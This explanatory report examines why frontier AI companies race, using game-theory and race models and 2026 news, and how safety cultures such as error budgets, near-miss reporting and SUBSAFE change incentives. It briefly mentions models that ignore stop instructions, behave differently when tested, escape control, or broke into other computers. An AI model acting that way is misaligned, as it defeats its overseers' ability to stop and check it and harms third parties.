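# Mechanisms for Collectively Governing Incentives in AI Development

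## Why can one AI company rarely change its incentives alone?

An incentive is anything that makes one choice more rewarding than another for a person, company or state. In AI development, the most important incentives act on frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. These companies gain revenue, investment and status by launching stronger models before their rivals. Collective governance of incentives means giving others a say in which choices are rewarded, whether employees, legislators, auditors, the public or the rival companies acting together.

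AI companies now say that they are moving too fast. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the improvement of the most capable models without halting development. Leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day, according to Martin's *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. But a company that slows down alone bears the disadvantages, while its rivals get much of the benefit.

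### What pays, and for whom

An engineer who finds, a week before a launch, that a new model sometimes ignores an instruction to stop may have reasons to keep quiet. Reporting the problem may delay the launch, and colleagues' bonuses may depend on the date. The engineer's promotion may depend on it too, since a finished product is easier to point to in a review than an accident that never happened. Keeping quiet usually has no bad consequences, because most small defects never hurt anyone. If part of the engineer's pay comes as company shares, the engineer also has a direct financial stake in the launch. The sums can be very large. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes ever-growing pay packages for AI talent and cites one of more than $200 million, with which Meta hired Ruoming Pang away from Apple.

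Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that the people who run, fund and staff AI companies care how their products affect others. They still treat companies as purely profit-seeking in their analysis, to consider the worst case, but warn that describing companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

Being early helps a company attract revenue, investors and recruits. Customers who have built their work around one model find it hard to switch, and the leader gets first pick of scarce chips, data and researchers. Investors who pay for computing power long before the revenue arrives have reason to ask how the company will stay ahead. Business scholars disagree about how large such first-mover advantages usually are. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and wait for clearer rules, and some of the studies that Askell and colleagues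 cite find that latecomers often do better. If coming second in AI proved to be only a small disadvantage, companies would be under much less pressure to be first.

Governments have rivals too. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that Amodei rejects a full pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Governments also face economic pressure not to slow AI development. Martin cites a projection that AI investment could reach 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, so a slowdown would hurt well beyond the AI industry. A state that regulates alone also risks losing AI companies, which Askell and colleagues think can move abroad fairly easily.

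### A game between two companies

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who neither made nor bought the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 cars with suspect brakes. A brake failure could have injured pedestrians, who had no part in the sale. A company tends to count only the harms that lead to lost sales, fines or lawsuits for it. Even a company with no competitors would therefore spend too little on preventing harm to outsiders, unless law or conscience led it to spend more.

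Competition adds a collective action problem, a situation in which all would gain if all held back, but each gains by not holding back. The companies end up worse off by their own standards. Outsiders can benefit from such a problem, as shoppers do when sellers fight a price war, but a race to skimp on safety harms outsiders as well as the companies.

In a simple example, two companies, A and B, each choose to be careful or fast. The payoffs are invented numbers that represent everything a company values, including avoiding accidents.

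| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| **A is fast** | A gets 8, B gets 2 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 6 by being careful and 8 by being fast. If B is fast, A gets 2 by being careful and 3 by being fast. A therefore does better by being fast whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both choose to be fast and get 3 each, though they could have had 6 each by both being careful.

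Even if A trusts B to be careful, A still does better by rushing. Suppose A thinks B will be careful with probability p. A's expected payoff is 6p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 4p if it is careful, and 8p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 5p if it rushes. Rushing is better by 1 + p, so the more A trusts B, the more A gains by rushing.

If both companies are racing and only A turns careful, A's payoff drops from 3 to 2 and B's climbs from 3 to 8. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Martin thinks the AI companies see themselves in something like one, in which none wants to slow down without some assurance that the others will not exploit it. In September 2026, technology analyst Dan Ives wrote that if OpenAI and Anthropic slow down, Meta and other model developers can use the time to catch up, and that China is not slowing at all (reported in Roytburg 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*).

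### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to examine how far a company would cut its precautions and what happens when more rivals join, which a game with two choices leaves out. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is drawn independently and uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then picks a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).

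A team's score is c − s, so each point of precaution lowers it by one point. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's precautions count, so a careful team that loses does nothing to reduce the danger.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who builds the AI, while a team with e = 1 finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with corner-cutting, so a team gains little from cutting corners when μ is large.

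Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. The calculation is simplest when no team knows any capability, even its own. All teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en). If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety.

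With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In the model, more enmity between teams always raises the risk. Adding teams usually raises it too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, extra teams lower the risk because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many rivals.

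Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the AI race in their model is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capabilities or only their own depends on the model's other parameters. Knowing everyone's can be safer when capability matters little relative to risk-taking (low μ) and enmity between teams is low.

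The percentages are not forecasts. The model has one finish line and one winner, whereas AI companies have so far been in something closer to an endless race to stay ahead. It also excludes agreements between teams. One of its assumptions is favorable to the companies, because every team suffers the full harm of a disaster and no outsiders are harmed. The danger in the table therefore comes from rivalry alone, without any externalities.

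### When cooperation becomes rational

Askell and colleagues start from the same kind of two-by-two table and ask what would make care the better choice. They use "cooperate" to mean maintaining an acceptable level of investment in safety while competing on everything else. A company should cooperate when, given what it expects its rival to do, care has a higher average payoff than speed. Five conditions favor cooperation, and each corresponds to a number in the game above.

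| Condition | What it does to the game | Example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Raises p, the expected chance that the rival is careful | Openness about plans and conduct |
| Shared upside | Raises the 6 that each gets when both are careful | Customers who pay more for safe products |
| Low exposure | Raises the 2 that a careful company gets against a fast one | Customers who stay with a careful company that has fallen behind |
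| Low advantage | Lowers the 8 that a fast company gets against a careful one | Fines or damages for unsafe releases |
| Shared downside | Lowers the 3 that each gets when both are fast | Liability that reaches the whole industry |

The conditions are not interchangeable, because trust helps only once the payoffs change. In the original game, trusting a rival to be careful achieves nothing and even adds to the temptation to be fast. If a penalty cuts the reward for outrunning a careful rival from 8 to 5, a company that expects its rival to be careful does better to be careful too (6 against 5), while one that expects speed still does better to be fast (3 against 2). Being careful is then the better choice if the chance of a careful rival is above one half. Two companies in that position could settle on care or on speed, and a credible promise might decide which.

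For care to be the better choice whatever the rival does, the payoffs must change in both columns of the table, so that care beats speed against both a careful rival and a fast one. This is hard for one company to do alone, because it can alter some of its own rewards but has little power over what its rival gains by rushing.

Askell and colleagues add that close competition makes all of this harder, because a small advantage is then enough to change who is ahead. Differing views of the danger also make it harder, because a company that thinks the risks are small sees little harm in racing, and its more worried rivals know it. In its charter, OpenAI makes an unusual attempt to lower the stakes by promising to stop competing and help if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building human-level general AI first.

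Openness looks good on this account and bad in the race model, but the two works are about different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues are concerned with how much each team knows about the others' capabilities, since a leader can use that knowledge to judge how closely a rival follows. Askell and colleagues discuss evidence of a company's safety intentions and practices. A company could in principle publish its safety tests without sharing details of its next model, though in practice a good safety test reveals a fair amount about capability.

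Real companies also interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than a one-round game suggests, provided that each can detect what the others do.

### What if safety pays?

Some people in the industry would dispute these payoffs. They would argue that businesses want AI that follows instructions and does not leak their data, so a careful company should win customers. Amodei has built Anthropic around a version of this idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he describes the aim as a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build carefully and succeed commercially, which leads its rivals to compete on safety.

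Market forces can plausibly encourage companies to make safe products. If buyers know how safe a product is and prefer safe ones, they will pay less for a dangerous one or refuse it, and accidents will damage the maker's reputation. Askell and colleagues accept that these forces work in many industries. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety, most plausibly because regulation, lawsuits and buyers together penalize safety failures.

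In the two-company game, suppose that being careful earns a company a premium worth 3. A company facing a careful rival now gets 9 from care and 8 from speed. Facing a fast rival, it gets 5 from care and 3 from speed. Both companies will therefore be careful out of self-interest, without any need for governance.

With a smaller premium of 1.5, a company facing a careful rival gets 7.5 from care and 8 from speed, so speed is the better choice. If the rival is fast, care is better because it brings 3.5 rather than 3. Each company therefore does best by doing the opposite of the other. One prospers as the careful supplier while its competitor races, so its success is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

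In AI, the premium for safety probably covers everyday problems but shrinks as the risks become more catastrophic, which is where it is most needed. Buyers can judge whether a model follows instructions, but they can hardly judge the chance that it will help someone build a weapon or escape its makers' control, and the makers are often unsure themselves. Waiting to see which products cause accidents is a poor way to judge them when one accident could be irreversible. Most of the victims might not be customers, and no company can pay damages beyond what it owns. Felstead similarly argues that there may be some profit in safe AI, but that fierce competition can distort the calculation.

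Anthropic's history fits the smaller premium better than the larger one. The company has done extremely well commercially, but strong products would explain that as well as a reputation for care would. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and that investing in risk prevention is no longer enough without a slower pace. If the race to the top had worked as hoped, competition would already be producing the necessary caution.

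### Investor pressure in 2026

Stock market listings have made investors' expectations unusually visible. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, which now invests heavily in AI, went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.75 trillion (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). Anthropic followed on 19 November with the largest share sale on record. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) put the proceeds at $93.5 billion and the company's valuation at about 40 times its sales over the previous year. People who buy at that price are paying for growth that hasn't happened yet. The shares traded about 10% lower the day after the debut, amid doubts about whether AI spending would bring returns soon enough. In its prospectus, Anthropic had told the same investors that AI could pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity.

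OpenAI has postponed its listing to 2027. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, cited safety concerns (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*) and called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Safety and valuation may both have been real motives. In June, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) had reported that the company was considering the same delay while Altman held out for a $1 trillion valuation.

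Markets first reacted to talk of a slowdown on Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, closed down 3.3%, and its competitor AMD closed down 4% (The News International, *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown*, 2026). SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, fell 10% in Tokyo (the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌*, 2026). Martin sees the reaction as a strong incentive against slowing down, even for executives who sincerely want to.

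The day's prices support that reading only in part. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) noted that oil was also climbing and that traders put the odds of an interest-rate rise that week at 88%. The S&P 500, a broad index of large US companies, fell just 0.48%. Roytburg found that Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose that morning. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained that if progress slows, such companies can stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they have, which chipmakers cannot do. Alphabet owns Google, itself a frontier developer, so the prospect of a slower race did not lower every developer's share price. Luria also doubted that any slowdown had begun, since no company had announced a moratorium on training, and he thought that companies would either all race or all agree to slow down.

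On 30 November, Anthropic acted alone and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches human intentions and values). It also said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to that work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened. That counts against any simple claim that shareholders punish restraint. But it is only one opening price, and investors may have judged the delay too short to threaten the company's position. A delay that let a competitor take its customers would be a much harder test of shareholder support, and no listed AI company has yet tried one.

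### Changing the game for everyone

Governing incentives collectively means using decisions that no single company controls to change the payoffs for all developers at once, or to give each developer good reason to expect the others to be careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back. The political scientist Dave Karpf asks who would do the requiring. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that regulations shape what markets reward and that the head of the leading company is the wrong person to set the pace.

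Several mechanisms might change an AI company's incentives. Engineers can build a safety culture, the shared habits and powers that determine how an organisation treats signs of danger, and employees can press their company to reward something other than speed. Rival companies can agree on common norms, as far as competition law allows. In public deliberation, ordinary people, often chosen by lot, meet to learn about a question and recommend an answer. Legislators can make cutting corners expensive, for instance through fines. Independent evaluators can test models and check companies' claims about them. A different corporate form, or public money, would change whose returns a developer has to consider.

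## What is a safety culture, and how does it change engineers' work?

A company's safety culture consists of the habits and powers that affect how its engineers handle problems. An engineer who finds a fault a week before a launch, for example, has more to consider than pay and promotion. Colleagues may expect a report or resent one. The company may have a rule about who can postpone the launch, or may require someone outside the project to approve it first.

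The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency used it in their review of the Chernobyl accident (IAEA, 1998). The agency's definition, which hardly changed between 1991 and 2016, describes characteristics and attitudes that give safety the attention it warrants "as an overriding priority" (ICRPaedia, *Safety culture*, 2019). Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, complains that this describes an ideal without saying how to reach it. In the more practical account he gives, people report their errors and near misses, and they trust the organisation to tell honest mistakes from recklessness. In an emergency, control passes to whoever knows most about the task, and afterwards the organisation draws the right conclusions and acts on them. He thinks managers can build such practices, whereas adults' values rarely change as planned.

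Reason offers airlines as evidence that culture matters. In 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst airlines to 1 in 11 million on the best, although airlines fly similar aircraft with similarly trained crews. He credits culture with most of the 42-fold gap, but he does not separate the effect of culture from that of money, which also differs greatly between airlines.

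A high-reliability organisation does hazardous work for long periods with very few serious accidents. Researchers developed the idea by studying two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control, power grid managers and firefighting teams. They reported that leaders valued both safety and performance, let people on the spot make decisions within a common culture, learned from small failures and kept plenty of backups. Karlene Roberts, one of the researchers, suggested that an organisation qualifies if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that almost any organisation still operating would pass this test. They would instead compare accident rates for a given activity, and by that measure aircraft carrier landings are rather unsafe.

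### Why a clean record misleads

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings, stiff from the cold, had let hot gas escape from a booster rocket. *Reflections on safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site by a former spacecraft test engineer, recounts how, the night before, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended a postponement. NASA managers pushed back until Thiokol's managers approved the launch.

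NASA already knew that hot gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights. The design allowed for no erosion, but the shuttles had returned safely, and managers began to treat the uneroded part of the ring as a safety margin. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known departure from safe practice because nothing has yet gone wrong. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) summarises her investigation as tracing the cause to specific social, political and economic conditions at NASA, which obscured other safety concerns as well as the O-rings.

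The shuttle's run of successful flights was poor evidence that it was safe. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission of inquiry, found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th flight. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was 0.99²⁴, or about 79%. If the managers were right, it was almost 100%. NASA's record was therefore likely under either estimate and did little to settle which was right. Over its whole life, the programme lost 2 shuttles in 135 missions, or 1 in 67.5. The eroded seals were much better evidence of the danger than the safe landings, but somebody had to treat them as a warning.

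### Reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Often only the people involved know about it. According to James Reason, they may keep quiet because reporting is extra work, because they suspect managers will do nothing, and above all because they fear getting themselves or a colleague into trouble.

US aviation reduces the fear of punishment by separating the body that collects reports from the one that punishes. Pilots report to NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator can, but it waives fines and licence suspensions if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and came from a pilot with a clean record over the previous five years. The pilot must also have sent NASA a report within ten days. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude therefore has a reason to report it promptly, since the report protects against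 a penalty if a controller noticed.

NASA's staff call the pilot with any questions, then remove the identifying details and destroy the original report. If reports were fully anonymous, staff couldn't call the pilot, and some managers would dismiss the reports as the work of troublemakers. Reports rose from about 400 a month at the start to more than 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s.

British Airways made its crews a similar promise. Reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number in the two most serious risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. These figures are encouraging, but the airline graded the risks itself, and Reason gives no comparison with other airlines. He also cites less encouraging Swedish research on workplace accidents, in which a reporting scheme brought more suggestions from staff but no significant fall in accidents. After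 researchers trained workers to recognise critical incidents, injuries became 56% less severe, but accidents were just as frequent.

Two people who helped run the aviation reporting programmes warn that disciplining a single person over a report could stop people from submitting reports.

### Stopping work, and the error budget

Thiokol's engineers could recommend a delay but not impose one, so their objection had no effect once their own managers overruled it. When engineers have the authority to stop work, they no longer have to convince managers to wait. Work halts first, and managers must show that it is safe to resume. But an engineer may still hesitate to take personal responsibility for an expensive delay, so some organisations agree on a rule that stops the work automatically.

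Google's version of such a rule is the error budget. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter in Google's handbook on keeping its services running, starts from a conflict of incentives. Google judges product developers largely on how fast they release new features, and reliability engineers on how rarely the service fails, so the developers push for releases and the reliability engineers resist them. The outcome may depend on who negotiates better.

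With an error budget, product managers first set a target for how much of the time the service must work. The budget is whatever the target leaves over. A 30-day month has 30 × 24 × 60 = 43,200 minutes, so a target of 99.9% allows 0.1% of that, or about 43 minutes of failure. Monitoring software counts the minutes. Developers may release new code while some of the budget remains, and releases stop once it is spent. Suppose a team counts failures over the latest 30 days:

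| Day | What happens | Minutes of failure in the latest 30 days | Minutes left | New releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counting begins | 0 | 43.2 | Allowed |
| 8 | A faulty release takes the service down for 30 minutes | 30 | 13.2 | Allowed |
| 19 | Another takes it down for 15 minutes | 45 | None | Stopped |
| 38 | The first failure is now more than 30 days old | 15 | 28.2 | Allowed |

The rule has the two teams argue once, before anyone knows whose release will suffer, about how much failure users should have to tolerate. Otherwise they would argue on day 19 about whether the next release was safe, with a launch date at stake. The rule also gives the developers their own reason to test more carefully before any freeze. From day 8 they have only 13 minutes left, and another bad release could block their launches for nearly three weeks.

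*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out such an agreement for an imaginary game service, using a four-week window. A freeze stops all changes except the most urgent repairs and security fixes. Any incident that uses more than 20% of the budget leads to a formal review, and the chief technology officer settles disputes over how the budget is calculated. Thurgood writes that the policy gives a team permission to work only on reliability when the data show a need for it, and is not a punishment.

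Google admits that all this depends on a reliability team with real authority to stop launches. Google (2018) also warns that if developers keep writing features during a freeze, the changes pile up and a series of broken releases is almost inevitable afterwards. In one policy that Google Cloud describes, exceeding the 30-day budget does not automatically block releases, because the policy deliberately favours development speed. A team that keeps running out of budget may also lower its target. That may be reasonable for a video site, but NASA's standard for O-rings slipped in much the same way.

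An error budget suits failures that are frequent, easy to count and reversible. A company can tolerate its website being broken for 43 minutes a month, but it cannot sensibly set a monthly allowance for helping someone build a weapon. Google treats some failures differently too. If a fault shows one user's private contacts to another, its handbook recommends taking the whole service down during the repair, even though this adds downtime.

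### Reviewing failures without blame

The person who knows most about a failure is often the person who caused it, and they have reason to leave things out if the reviewers are looking for someone to blame. Google's *Postmortem Culture* describes reviews that avoid blame. Teams decide in advance which events require a review, such as any loss of data or an outage above a certain length, so starting one doesn't imply that anyone is at fault. The reviewers assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. They then ask why that information was wrong or incomplete, and what would prevent a repeat.

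A Google engineer once released a change that unexpectedly took down a critical service. He reversed it immediately, and the outage lasted four minutes. Colleagues awarded him two small bonuses, and when he described the incident at a company meeting, thousands of employees and Google's founders applauded. An engineer who feared blame might have spent those minutes looking for a less noticeable fix.

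Google traces this approach to healthcare and aviation, where mistakes can be fatal. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) describes the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's similar view that people's errors are products of their work environment, so preventing the errors means changing the environment. Hindsight hides the environment's role because it draws attention to what someone did wrong and away from what made sense at the time.

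Reason would keep some blame, since staff would not respect a system that excused sabotage or drunkenness. He recommends Neil Johnston's test of whether someone else with the same training, seeing events as they unfolded, would probably have acted the same way. If so, blaming the individual only obscures the faults in the system.

Near misses deserve equally thorough reviews. Disasters usually result from several failures together, according to Paul Sullivan, a retired US vice admiral (McKnight, 2019, *Former COMNAVSEA Sullivan Packs House at Carderock for Lecture on Submarine Safety*). An organisation that fixes only the most obvious failure may leave four or five others in place. Google says its reviews have led to fewer outages, but gives no figures.

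### Independent sign-off in the US Navy

In April 1963 the US submarine Thresher sank during a deep dive with 129 people aboard. About 3,000 of its pipe joints had to withstand full sea pressure. At its last maintenance, the shipyard tested 145 of them, on the condition that testing did not delay the ship, and found 14% substandard. That rate implied more than 400 weak joints, yet the Navy let the submarine sail. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003), given to Congress after NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, reports that investigators concluded at least one joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room.

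Within two months the Navy created a safety programme called SUBSAFE. It covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and to recover from flooding, which keeps the extra work manageable. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2012) describes how the programme divides power between three offices. A programme manager is responsible for cost and schedule, but can choose only from designs that a separate technical authority has approved. An independent safety office audits both. Before a submarine goes to sea, the three meet to review the evidence, and any of them can halt certification until the others resolve a problem. An engineer who finds a problem can therefore report it to someone who is not responsible for the delivery date.

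The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, but it has never lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. The Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard, was not certified. *Reflections on safety* attributes the loss to the missing certification, but Sullivan testified that the evidence points to causes that SUBSAFE would not have addressed.

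The comparison makes SUBSAFE look a little more effective than it was, because losses were already becoming rarer. Leveson lists only three between 1945 and 1963, or about one every six years. Even at that slower rate, the Navy could have expected to lose around six more submarines by Sullivan's 2003 testimony. Better ships and training may explain part of the improvement.

The Navy has never abolished the programme, so nobody knows what would happen without it. But the programme had weakened by the mid-1980s, when auditors were finding discrepancies and SUBSAFE components were failing. A senior review found complacency "fostered by past success", and staff had begun to see standards as goals rather than requirements. No submarine sank as a result. The Navy made the safety office independent in 1985 and, after the review, extended audits from individual ships to whole facilities and its own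 headquarters.

Staff cuts later became a threat. From 1998 the submarine command hired more than 1,000 engineers to replace an ageing workforce, but had a net gain of only 300. Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that compulsory downsizing continued and that he worried about the Navy's ability to check its own work. He did not link any accident to the cuts in his testimony. In his later lecture he said success is dangerous because, after a couple of changes of leadership, the people in charge have never experienced the tragedy. To counter this, the Navy holds annual training in which staff listen to a recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

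NASA was studying SUBSAFE when it lost Columbia in February 2003. Two months earlier, NASA (2002) had noted that the Navy rarely waived its safety requirements and that a separate organisation checked compliance. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle, by contrast, was flying with more than 3,000 waivers for about 4,000 of its most critical components.

### The assurance case

Anyone who signs off on a system needs solid evidence to examine. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, such as "this model will stop when its operator tells it to". The writers divide this into smaller claims, for example that the model stops on command during long tasks and that it behaves the same whether or not it identifies the situation as a test. For each smaller claim, they provide evidence and state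 the assumptions it depends on.

In an assurance case, a bad test result contradicts a particular claim, and the project has no complete argument for launching until someone repairs that claim or limits how customers may use the model. In an ordinary launch meeting, the same result would be one worry among many, and the engineer would have to show that it justifies a delay. Under SUBSAFE, the Navy similarly will not certify a weld or test without a verifiable record, however well someone did the work. It also does not rely on estimated probabilities of failure, because they usually cannot be verified.

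Assurance cases can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft that had an assurance case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and so missed the danger. Kroll and colleagues describe the general hazard as doing risk management for its own sake.

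### Measuring the effect

Hospitals provide some of the best data on whether such practices save lives, because deaths after surgery are common enough to count. Surgical teams using the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm details such as the patient's identity and the instrument count. The pauses give a nurse an expected moment to question a surgeon, much as a stop rule does for an engineer.

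*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison at 101 hospitals after the province pressed all of them to adopt one.

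| | Eight hospitals (Haynes and colleagues) | Ontario (Urbach and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | From 1.5% to 0.8% | From 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | From 11.0% to 7.0% | From 3.86% to 3.82% |

Deaths fell by nearly half in the first study, but the changes in Ontario were small enough to be due to chance. The Ontario figures are compatible with a fall of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with a halving.

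The most likely explanation is that the two groups of hospitals used the same checklist differently. The eight hospitals had local leaders who trained their teams and watched how they used it. Ontario's hospitals reported that they were using it, but a team can tick every box without anybody speaking up. The results may also differ because Ontario's patients were at lower risk to begin with, which left less room for improvement. The eight-hospital study had no comparison group, so some of its gain may have come from other changes or from staff knowing that researchers were watching. Neither study can separate these explanations, but Ontario's experience gives reason to doubt that a mandate alone will produce the larger effect.

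Safety climate is workers' shared impression of how seriously their organisation takes safety. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis, found that workplaces with a better safety climate had fewer injuries. But injuries predicted climate better than climate predicted injuries, so part of the link probably arises because accidents make workers think worse of their employer. Workers' view of management's commitment to safety was the most reliable predictor of injuries.

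### Can managers create a culture?

The sociologist Susan Silbey doubts that managers can install a culture. In *Taming Prometheus*, Silbey (2009) argues that culture emerges from everything people in an organisation do, including their conflicts, and that nobody can turn it into a tool for preventing accidents. She also objects that programmes to improve safety culture tend to measure the attitudes of the lowest-ranking workers, who then receive the blame despite having the least power over budgets and deadlines. The phrase "safety culture" was barely used before 1980, but in *Talking about safety and culture* Silbey counts more than 2,250 articles using it between 2000 and 2007. She connects its rise with the retreat of regulation and shared insurance, which had spread the costs of dangerous technology across society.

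Silbey's objection applies most strongly to posters and attitude surveys. Reason had already conceded that values are hard to change, and his proposals concern reporting rules and discipline, which managers do control. Silbey herself suggests that competing centres of power inside an organisation can make technology safer. SUBSAFE's three offices are a good example, and they work because each can refuse the others. Her point about power still applies to a company whose chief executive can overrule or abolish the safety office.

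Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued after the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident that some accidents are inevitable in certain systems. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so trouble spreads before anyone can understand it. Safety devices add complexity and can make matters worse. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of metal installed as a safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems when an accident would be catastrophic.

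High-reliability researchers answered with their field studies, which seemed to show complex, tightly coupled systems operating with very few accidents. One of them, Todd La Porte, also objected that they were describing how certain organisations worked and had never promised that good management could prevent every accident. Dulac and colleagues think the examples actually support Perrow. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers loosened the coupling by keeping aircraft far enough apart that controllers have time to correct mistakes. The researchers themselves wrote that staff in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", which AI developers cannot say about their models. Dulac and colleagues still find Perrow too pessimistic, because engineers can remove hazards or simplify a design instead of adding backups.

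The organisations in these studies also had unusually little reason to take risks. In peacetime, an aircraft carrier's crew can cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences, because the ship's main purpose is training. In war, the same crew has to weigh safety against speed. A company racing its rivals to release a model faces that conflict all the time, and every cancelled launch puts it at some disadvantage.

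## How well do safety practices hold up inside AI companies?

Researchers know much less about safety practices in AI companies than about those on aircraft carriers or in hospitals. Most studies rely on a small number of interviews, often with engineers outside the frontier developers, and do not include accident counts from before and after a change in practice. The most detailed case is OpenAI's published account of how it missed signs in mid-2026 that its models were breaking into other computers.

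### Hazard analysis in 2022

Hazard analysis means listing what could go wrong with a system and planning against it. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people about it for half an hour each, including the safety lead at a large self-driving car company, the co-founder of a start-up and several consultants. The researchers had approached 37 people through personal contacts and expected more to agree. They suspected people were wary of the subject because admitting knowledge of a risk can create legal liability. Two of the eight asked to see the questions first.

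All eight interviewees thought hazards deserved attention, but only one described a formal process that their company tracked. Formal methods were common mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, teams often skipped the work because it seemed slow, and some organisations had discouraged staff from looking for hazards, to avoid blame for knowing about them. One interviewee had introduced a new method at a company, which liked the thinking it encouraged but found the method too complicated for the team's schedule. Another said the work never ends, because you have to start again as soon as you finish a review.

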